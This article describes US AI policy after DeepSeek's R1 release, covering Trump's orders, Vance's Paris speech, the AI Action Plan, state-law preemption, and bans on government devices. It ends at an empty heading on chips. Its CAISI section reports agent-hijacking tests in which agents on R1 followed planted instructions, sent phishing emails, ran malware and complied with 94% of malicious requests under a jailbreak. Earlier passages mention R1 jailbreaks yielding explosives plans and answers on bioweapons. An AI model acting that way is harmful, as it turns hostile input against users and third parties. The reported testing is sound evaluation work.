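# The Trump administration's response to DeepSeek and its policy of winning the AI race

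## DeepSeek's release and Trump's "wake-up call" remark

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office as US president, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable artificial intelligence (AI) model. The model alarmed American investors and politicians the following week, a reaction known as the DeepSeek shock. On 27 January investors sold technology shares so heavily that the chipmaker Nvidia lost more value in a day than any US company had before. That evening Trump told Republican members of Congress at a dinner that the model should be a "wake-up call".

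Within six months, Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that he came to talk about opportunity, not safety, and the White House had published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Trump had set much of his AI policy in motion before the shares fell, so the shock may not have caused these events.

### What R1 could do and what it cost

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company founded by Liang Wenfeng. In December 2024 it released V3, a large language model, or a system that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which is V3 with further training in reasoning. Before R1 answers, it writes out a long series of intermediate steps, where it can catch its own mistakes. R1's nearest American counterpart was o1, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

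*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method. The model produced sixteen answers to each mathematics or coding question, and an automatic check marked which were right. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that had scored above the average of the sixteen. At this stage the model had no worked solutions to copy. An early version's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

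o1 stayed ahead on other tests, scoring 75.7% to R1's 71.5% on graduate-level science questions and 47.0% to 30.1% on short factual ones. The research group Epoch AI, in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, counted eleven benchmarks with scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. It suspected that o1 was slightly better than this count suggests, since developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models. But DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60. Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin and thought a more efficient model could explain only some of it.

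R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues concede that users can weaken a public model's safety protections by training it further, and that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives. They rate its built-in safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

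The figure that made DeepSeek famous, a training cost of under $6 million, comes from the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is for V3, the base model, not R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report states that this total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries and, because it is based on a rental price, does not show what it would cost to buy the 2,048 chips in the cluster.

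The reasoning training that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, counted the same way. This figure was not public in January because the first version of the R1 paper omitted it, as CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million. The two runs together cost roughly $5.9 million. Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, compared this with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost. The comparison is loose because OpenAI has never published detailed figures for its models.

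Some people doubted DeepSeek's stated training cost and suspected that it had a hidden stock of better chips. Epoch AI checked the claim by estimating how much computation the training required. Training a model takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in the 55 days of the run, DeepSeek's chips needed to work at only about 23% of their theoretical speed, which is unremarkable. The claim therefore looks sound, but it covers only the final runs, not what DeepSeek spent learning how to do them.

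### The policy already in motion

American AI policy was changing in the same days. Its starting point was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it. Biden's order directed agencies to study the effects of AI on cybersecurity, education, civil rights and other matters. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it also required AI developers to report the results of their safety tests to the government, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Internet Governance Project (2025) adds that, for open models, the order directed the Commerce Department to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it.

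The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to the White House, and so ended the duty to report safety tests. The Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* described the repeal as "fulfilling a campaign pledge". DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal. Business Insider (2025) covered both events on 22 January, as separate items in a round-up. It took R1 as a sign that China was "a formidable competitor", five days before the markets reacted.

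On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a plan led by OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank to spend $500 billion of private money on data centres in the United States. The plan assumed that progress in AI needs enormous numbers of chips, an assumption that investors came to doubt six days later.

Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. In it Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy of American dominance in AI. The order also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave the White House 180 days to write an AI action plan. *DeepSeek Emergence Comes as Trump Focuses on AI*, published in RFID Journal, put the deadline at 22 July. Three officials were to lead the work: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser;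 David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Michael Waltz, the national security adviser.

It helps at this point to separate three kinds of policy that people often run together.

- **Acceleration** is policy meant to speed the development and use of AI, by removing rules, building infrastructure or promoting adoption. The repeal of Order 14110 is an example.
- **Caution** is policy that tests, limits or slows AI because of dangers in the technology itself, whoever builds it. Biden's requirement to report safety tests is an example.
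- **Restriction of China** is policy that keeps chips, models or know-how from China, or keeps Chinese models out of the United States. An example is the set of export controls under which companies need a government licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers.

A government can restrict China while accelerating AI development at home, and neither involves caution in this sense. Banning DeepSeek's app for fear of Chinese spying would count as restricting China, even if the ban's sponsors called it a safety measure.

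### The fall in shares

By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot had passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, fell 17% that day and lost $589 billion in market value. According to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore, that was the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history, more than double the previous record of about $279 billion. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reports that the chip designer Broadcom fell 17.4%, Alphabet 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%. The technology sector as a whole lost about $1 trillion.

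Beatrice Nolan of Fortune explained the sell-off. Silicon Valley had assumed that better AI would come from more computing power and more advanced chips. If DeepSeek could match the leaders with fewer and weaker chips, AI companies might not need to buy so many from Nvidia.

Cheaper AI does not necessarily reduce demand for chips. When people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they sometimes use more of it in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Nolan noted that cheaper AI might raise demand for chips in this way, and Nvidia pointed out that running such models for customers takes large numbers of its processors. Some of the news was also old. DeepSeek had published V3, with its cost, in December, and Epoch AI judged that the company had developed most of the ingredients of R1's success during 2024.

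### Trump's words that evening

Trump spoke at 5:33 p.m. at his golf resort in Miami. The official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), is twenty pages long. Most of it is about the border, taxes, tariffs and the election, and about half a page is about AI.

Trump said that no future president should be able to "sabotage our economy" with rules, and boasted that the week before he had revoked Biden's "destructive artificial intelligence regulations" so that AI companies could "once again focus on being the best". He then said he had been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and much less expensive method of AI, which he thought was good "because you don't have to spend as much money". But he was not sure that what he had read was true, telling the audience that "nobody really knows".

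Trump then said that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". DW's version of the sentence begins with "Hopefully", a word that does not appear in the official transcript. Trump praised American scientists, repeated that the news could be "very much a positive development", and ended by promising that "we're going to unleash our tech companies" and "dominate the future like never before".

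Trump sounded less alarmed about China than the phrase "wake-up call" suggests on its own. In the passage on AI, he used the phrase once and the word "positive" four times. He wanted industry to compete, at lower cost if possible, and he offered deregulation, part of which he had already carried out. Of the three kinds of policy, the passage contains only acceleration. He did not mention AI safety, and he proposed no testing of models and no measures against DeepSeek.

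Even Trump's push to accelerate AI was inconsistent. Earlier in the same speech, he threatened tariffs of 25, 50 or even 100 percent on foreign computer chips to bring factories back from Taiwan. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) asked Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, about the threat. Trager saw a "clear tension" between the tariffs and the drive to build data centres, because their chips would cost far more.

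Over the weekend before Trump's speech, Alexandr Wang, head of the American company Scale AI, had also called DeepSeek "a wake up call for America". He wanted the country to "race faster" and to tighten export controls on chips to restrict China. Trump did not take up the second proposal. When a reporter asked him soon afterwards whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he answered "No" and called it "a very good development", according to an exchange that the Internet Governance Project published on 11 February. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that he expected national security officials to view DeepSeek less favourably.

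### David Sacks's post

Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had chosen as his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, made the administration's most explicit link between DeepSeek and the repeal. He wrote on X on 27 January that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive", and he praised Trump for revoking Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" He wrote that he was confident in the United States, "but we can't be complacent". Fox Business, in *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, paraphrased him as writing that R1 "proves" the race will be very competitive, but The Daily Beast, in *Trump's AI Czar Says Don't Panic Despite Tech Stock Bloodbath*, quoted him as writing "shows".

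Sacks was defending a decision that Trump had made on the day R1 came out. His defence works only if Biden's order held American developers back and China put no comparable burden on its own. Meyer disputed the claim about China, which had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. The duty that Davis Polk describes in Biden's order was to report test results, and the post names no model delayed by that requirement.

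The next day, in an interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks estimated the American lead at three to six months. He called R1 roughly comparable to o1, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier, while Biden's order was in force.

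## The administration's case for winning the race

In his post, Sacks defended a single decision. The administration later made its wider case in Vance's Paris speech of 11 February 2025 and the AI Action Plan of 23 July.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit, the third large international meeting on AI, which the leaders of France and India co-hosted. An earlier meeting had "AI safety" in its title, but Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He made four main points, according to the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the partner that other countries chose. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship,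 and that it would make workers more productive without replacing them.

He spent the most time on regulation. He complained about the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires companies to police misinformation, and about the legal costs that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, imposes on small firms. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. He argued that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

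Vance was also suspicious of companies that ask for safety rules. A large company can afford lawyers to help it comply, but a startup may not be able to, so the rules can protect the large company from competition. He said that those who demand regulation most aggressively very often have an incumbent's advantage already, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a fair question, but a rule that benefits a large company may also prevent harm. Legislators can also write rules that apply only to large companies, as California did later that year.

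Vance talked about "hostile foreign adversaries" and "authoritarian regimes" without naming China or DeepSeek. He said such regimes had stolen AI and used it for spying, censorship and propaganda, and he promised to protect American chips and AI from theft. He warned other countries that cheap, subsidised technology from these regimes, such as security cameras and 5G equipment, would chain them to "an authoritarian master". If a deal seems too good to be true, he added, remember that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". Some listeners may have thought of DeepSeek, whose free app had topped Apple's chart two weeks earlier, but the transcript doesn't confirm that Vance did. The measures he promised would restrict China and have little to do with caution.

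Near the end, he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon "dangerous in the wrong hands" but a tool for liberty in the right ones. He then said this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not say which concerns would remain or what the government would do about them. The comparison treats the danger as depending on who holds the weapon, and leaves out the possibility that the makers of an AI system might fail to control it.

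The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, it praised Vance for supporting "permissionless innovation" and rejecting regulation based on the precautionary principle, under which developers must deal with possible harms before they go ahead.

Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement. He did not mention the statement in his speech, but said that countries needed international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it.

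### The AI Action Plan

The White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* by declaring that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to AI Law Wiki, the plan contains 90 policy actions. The White House grouped them into three "pillars."

The first pillar is innovation. Officials would ask businesses which federal rules hold AI back, then revise or repeal them. Agencies would limit the AI funding they give to states whose regulations might make it less effective. The government would buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It would also encourage small businesses to use open-weight models.

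Under the infrastructure pillar, the government would exempt data centres from some environmental reviews, offer federal land for building them, and keep power plants from closing too early.

The third pillar, international diplomacy and security, combines sales to allies with restrictions on China. The Commerce Department would help American companies sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software. It would also consider location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling, and would write new export controls on the components of chip-making machines.

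Parts of the plan also deal with dangers in the technology itself. The White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time, "are poorly understood", and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It therefore proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on control, and on making models harder to manipulate. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military technology, would lead the programme. People worried about AI would want this research too, but the White House justified it as a way to use AI more, arguing that the armed forces cannot easily rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake.

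The plan left testing largely to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that had already worked on testing as the AI Safety Institute, its name until June 2025. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also check foreign models for backdoors, and Chinese ones for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It would test American models "in partnership with" their developers. The White House did not propose requiring developers to submit their models, and it set no test result that would stop a release.

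To prepare for accidents and attacks, the plan called on CAISI and its parent agency to work with industry so that emergency teams would know how to respond when an AI system fails. The government's cybersecurity agency would add AI to its instructions for handling incidents.

The firmest of these proposals concerns custom-made DNA, which laboratories can order and a malicious customer could use to build a dangerous pathogen. The White House wanted every institution that receives federal research money to buy only from suppliers that check both the sequence ordered and the customer's identity. It asked for a way to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

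These measures do not bind AI companies directly. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes the plan as applying mainly to the government, and the White House listed the measures as "recommended policy actions". Agencies would have to turn them into orders, contracts or funding conditions. The DNA rule would then bind laboratories with federal grants, and the rule on ideological bias would bind companies that want to sell models to the government. Even if agencies carried out the whole plan, a company could release a frontier model to the public without any federal safety test.

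### The argument for racing

No official laid the case out as a formal argument, but it has four steps.

1. The country that leads in AI will set the world's standards and gain economic and military power.
2. Rules slow the leader down.
3. Its rivals will not slow down.
4. So the leader should remove the rules.

The White House made the first claim on the opening page of the plan. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agreed that the American lead mattered but did not think a lead was enough. In a comment included in the White House's list of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the company said it looked forward to carrying out the plan "while ensuring appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and keeping strong export controls. Such a comment reflects the worry that a country can lead in AI and still suffer a disaster caused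 by its own systems.

In the plan, the White House argued that because American models are the most capable, their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The leading country therefore sees each danger first. That is a good reason to want the lead, but also to test models thoroughly. A government that depends on developers' cooperation may not see those dangers early.

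Some rules probably do slow the leader. But a company that moves faster by skipping precautions may cause accidents that harm other people. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made this objection when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The California Attorney General's Office says in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from "unsafe experiments".

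Trump defended the claim in an executive order of December 2025, eleven months before the lawsuit. He argued that different rules in fifty states are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, but did not discuss who pays for accidents. His argument is weaker against laws like California's on frontier models, which applies only to the largest developers.

The White House also weakened its own claim when it explained why hospitals and other critical sectors are slow to adopt AI. It blamed complex regulation, but also distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", which implies that some rules would speed up adoption.

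Others doubted that deregulation would help small companies most. Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation*, reported critics' complaint that the plan was "doing Big Tech a big favor". The White House lists Amazon, Meta and the head of Nvidia among those who praised the plan. Vance had told governments to be wary when incumbents ask for regulation, and it seems reasonable to be as wary of their praise for deregulation.

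The administration offered the least evidence for the claim that rivals will not slow down. Sacks had taken it for granted in his post, but Meyer had pointed to China's own new safety rules. In the plan, the White House cited China's rapidly growing electricity grid but did not discuss China's AI rules. Those rules may be lighter in practice, or Beijing might drop them if they got in the way, but neither is obvious. The claim could also be self-fulfilling, since Chinese officials who hear that the United States will never slow down have less reason to slow down themselves.

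Even if all three claims are right, they justify repealing only the rules that do more harm by slowing AI development than they prevent. The White House accepted this in practice, since it wanted to repeal rules that "unnecessarily" hinder AI and proposed new ones on DNA orders and chip exports. Much of the dispute is therefore about the value of particular safeguards, which the existence of a race does not settle.

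### What the race is for

The administration's texts describe at least three prizes. One is market share. The White House wrote that the benefits would go to "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, was quoted in a White House release (2025) as wanting to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". Another prize is military power, and the plan includes measures to spread AI through the armed forces. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarised the policy as a race with China in which AI dominance is the foundation of national security. The third is capability: "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world".

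These goals often support one another. More sales pay for more research, and better models are easier to sell. Meta's Joel Kaplan combined two of the goals when he said the race was about "US economic power & national security".

But these goals can conflict. Selling advanced chips to China would raise American market share but also help China build more capable models. A country competing for customers might want strict safety standards if buyers trust tested products, while a country that cares only about having the best model first would see testing mainly as a delay. An army needs reliable systems, which are not always the most capable ones.

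The White House compared AI to the space race but did not say whether it meant a contest for market share or a race to build some very powerful AI first. The space race had a clear finish, the Moon landing. A contest for market share has none, so a government could not use it to judge when slowing down would be safe. If the first country to build some very powerful AI would win permanently, the case for speed would be stronger, but so would the case for making sure that its builders could control it.

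### From the plan to the fight over state laws

Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI packages and ideological bias in the models that federal agencies buy. None of them implemented the plan's measures on testing, incident response or DNA screening.

The administration had more trouble with the states. Earlier in 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, members of both parties and Republican governors had objected to the ban over child safety and states' rights. Later that month the White House took a softer position in the plan, writing that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

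States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm Multistate.ai that S&P Global reported. In January, Trump ended the federal duty to report safety tests, but California's frontier AI law, signed in September, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

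On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He justified the order by arguing that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race. He also argued that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders.

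A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law, but that means statutes, treaties and regulations that Congress has authorised. Trump therefore used indirect means:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, expected Colorado's to be on it.
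- States on that list would lose access to some of the money in a $42.45 billion broadband programme, namely the part not meant for building networks.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers were to draft a national law to override conflicting state laws, while leaving alone those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

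A year later, the results are mixed. Colorado was the first big test. Its 2024 law would have made companies assess and manage the risk that AI discriminates against people in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. From January 2027, companies there will have to tell people when AI plays a part in such decisions and let them ask for a human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but industry had criticised the law for two years and the state had already delayed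 it.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC had earlier called the national framework that the White House sent to Congress in March "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

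Congress could settle the matter, but it has not passed a law. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed blocking state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan called instead for a federal law that would leave stronger state protections in place. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and if Trahan's version became law, states could keep some of the strict rules that Trump's order was meant to remove.

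## What DeepSeek changed in US policy

People have described DeepSeek's effect on American policy in three ways. Some think it pushed the administration towards acceleration. Project DISCO, a policy blog run by a technology trade group, credits the company with "forcing the realization that we are in a global race". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told the House science committee that R1 was an "AI Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. He added that it made his "worst fears" come true, so he was already worried about China (Thierer, 2025). The best evidence for this view is the AI Action Plan's support for open-weight models, which Takshashila Institution's *Open Source AI Becomes a Strategic Priority* (2025) calls "The Real DeepSeek Effect".

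Others think the administration had already chosen acceleration and used DeepSeek to justify it. When another Chinese model, Kimi K3, alarmed Washington in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) observed that Sacks's prescription was "the same one he's championed for years". The order of events in January 2025 is the best evidence on this question.

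A third view is that DeepSeek mainly led to restrictions on China. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes such measures, described the reaction in Congress as "escalating restrictions". Its main example was a bill from Senator Josh Hawley to ban trade in AI technology with China, along with joint research and some investment. Congress did not pass the bill, but other restrictions went further.

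### How officials wrote the plan

Trump's repeal of Biden's order can't have been a reaction to R1, since he had promised it during the campaign. He ordered an action plan three days after R1's release and four days before shares fell, so that order could conceivably have been a reaction. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025), that officials had worked on the order "during transition", before Trump took office, and had debated whether to commission another strategy or a list of actions. Both orders were meant to accelerate AI development, and Trump would almost certainly have signed them without DeepSeek.

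DeepSeek could still have changed the plan's timing or contents. On 30 January the law firm Mintz (2025) suggested that DeepSeek's emergence might lead the administration to finish the plan early, but the White House published it on 23 July, a day after its deadline.

In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios runs, asked the public for ideas for the AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments (White House, 2025). Dean Ball, a policy writer who became the plan's main drafter, joined the office in mid-April, MeriTalk reported. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball recalled that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version. He spent most of the remaining time negotiating with agencies, each of which saw only the passages that concerned it until the last minute. He also used AI to simulate objections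 they might raise.

Ball said he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined. He joined almost three months after R1's release, so his ideas may still have come after it.

Neither man mentioned DeepSeek in these accounts, though both named other causes. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek didn't influence the policy, since officials may not like to credit a Chinese company and the interviewers didn't ask about it. Kratsios traced the plan to sell allies complete packages of American AI to Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei but found that the United States had no convenient package to offer instead. He explained the modest place of risk testing by criticising Biden's officials as "manically obsessed with existential risk".

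In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said the plan was relatively silent on AI governance partly because the administration was not then receptive to the subject, and partly because he thought Congress should deal with it. Both reasons come from American politics and would have applied without R1.

The same goes for data centres. Biden had signed an order to speed their construction on 14 January 2025. Fox News noted two weeks later that Trump had left it in place, though he eventually replaced it with his own. If anything, R1 was a reason to build less. Itamar Friedman, head of the Israeli startup Qodo, told Meyer that the administration would do well to invest in smaller companies and academia, because huge clusters of chips now looked less necessary for leading research. Sacks answered such doubts on Fox News by saying that American companies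 would copy DeepSeek's efficient methods and still need the data centres. He may have been right, but he was defending a plan that Trump had announced before the shock.

DeepSeek probably did make it easier to win support for acceleration. Ball described a Republican coalition that included both technology enthusiasts and people who deeply distrusted technology companies. In an interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025, *Scaling Laws*), he complained that people fall back on "China, China, China" when they can't agree on anything else. A successful Chinese model strengthens that argument, but the effect was limited. Five months after the DeepSeek shock, the Senate still rejected the ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have been one of the largest steps toward acceleration.

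### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Companies also cited DeepSeek in their March 2025 comments to the White House on the plan, though OpenAI and Anthropic drew different lessons from the model. Just Security also lists Google, think tanks and business groups among the respondents.

OpenAI's letter (Lehane, 2025) opens with a line about "global dominance" from Trump's January order. The company argued that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China*, 2025). It asked the government to protect developers' use of copyrighted text for training and to relieve them of burdensome state laws, both of which would accelerate AI development.

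According to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, OpenAI also proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese-made equipment, as well as Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. It compared DeepSeek with Huawei and warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. That is a real possibility under Chinese law, but OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the ban, since DeepSeek was charging about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price.

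Anthropic told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious. It concluded that the government needed to be able to test both foreign and American models quickly for such dangers. Besides this cautionary measure, Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on chips, which would restrict China, and a large expansion of electricity supply to accelerate AI development.

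R1 doesn't seem to have changed either company's mind, and each took it as new evidence for policies it already wanted. OpenAI (2025) presented its proposals as building on its Economic Blueprint, published a week before R1's release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for strong chip controls in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January.

The White House adopted OpenAI's opposition to state rules and Anthropic's interest in testing for weapons risks, but did not require developers to take part in the testing. It did not propose to ban Chinese models.

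### Open-weight models

The clearest sign of DeepSeek's influence is the section on open-weight models in *America's AI Action Plan*, although the document never names the company. The White House argues there that open models could become global standards in business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". It calls for the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values". To help startups and academics build them, it proposes a market where they could buy computing power for short periods, as traders buy commodities, without signing long contracts with large cloud companies.

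The worry behind these acceleration measures was fairly new. Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese laboratories at first built their models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. American critics of open models therefore feared that such models were helping China. After R1, Americans could also worry that developers around the world would build on Chinese models. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* has "American DeepSeek" in its subtitle. Nathan Lambert, who wrote it, had helped write a research institute's comment on the plan and had discussed AI with White House staff.

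The Trump administration would probably have supported open models even without DeepSeek. In July 2024, even Biden's Commerce Department had advised against restricting them. But DeepSeek gave the administration more reason to present open models as part of a contest with China over global standards.

Companies also changed course. After R1's success, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. DeepSeek may have sped up American open models more by putting competitive pressure on companies than by influencing the plan, which let developers decide whether to release their models openly.

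It's less clear that DeepSeek itself was necessary. Thierer told Congress that Alibaba, another Chinese company, announced a new version of its Qwen model within days of R1 and claimed it was better. Without DeepSeek, Washington might have had a similar scare later in 2025, perhaps with a smaller fall in share prices.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and on 30 September 2025 CAISI published its results for DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a May update of R1, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and other agencies.

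The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every performance test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the leading American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. This complicates DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many tokens to finish a task.

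The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) ordinary jobs in a simulated setting and planted malicious instructions in the material they handled. Agents running on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware. When testers used a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

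Tests of how easily someone can hijack a model are normally a precaution, but the government used the results to restrict China, or at least to discourage Americans from using Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited them as proof of American superiority and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. CAISI did not propose a minimum standard that American models would also have to meet. Without DeepSeek, CAISI might eventually have tested Qwen or another Chinese model, but probably with less urgency.

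### Bans on government devices

Officials restricted DeepSeek's app much faster. The US Navy told its members not to use it on 24 January 2025, three days before the fall in shares. On 28 January the White House press secretary said the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025). Texas banned the app from state government devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Parts of the Commerce Department told staff not to use it in March. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Congress that people used the chatbot over 800 million times that month (Fist, 2025), which may help explain why officials hurried.

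In February 2025, members of both parties introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from all federal devices. Congress later included a narrower ban, covering the Defense Department, in the annual defense act that Trump signed that December.

These bans restrict China, since officials mainly feared that DeepSeek would have to give user data to the Chinese government. DeepSeek's success caused the bans, because officials would not have banned an app that nobody used. But they were following an established practice. Congress had banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022, and the Texas order also covered two Chinese social media apps. Officials would probably have banned another popular Chinese chatbot too.

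The bans left the public free to use DeepSeek. In July 2026, policymakers in Washington had still not settled whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models more widely, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026).

### The argument over chips

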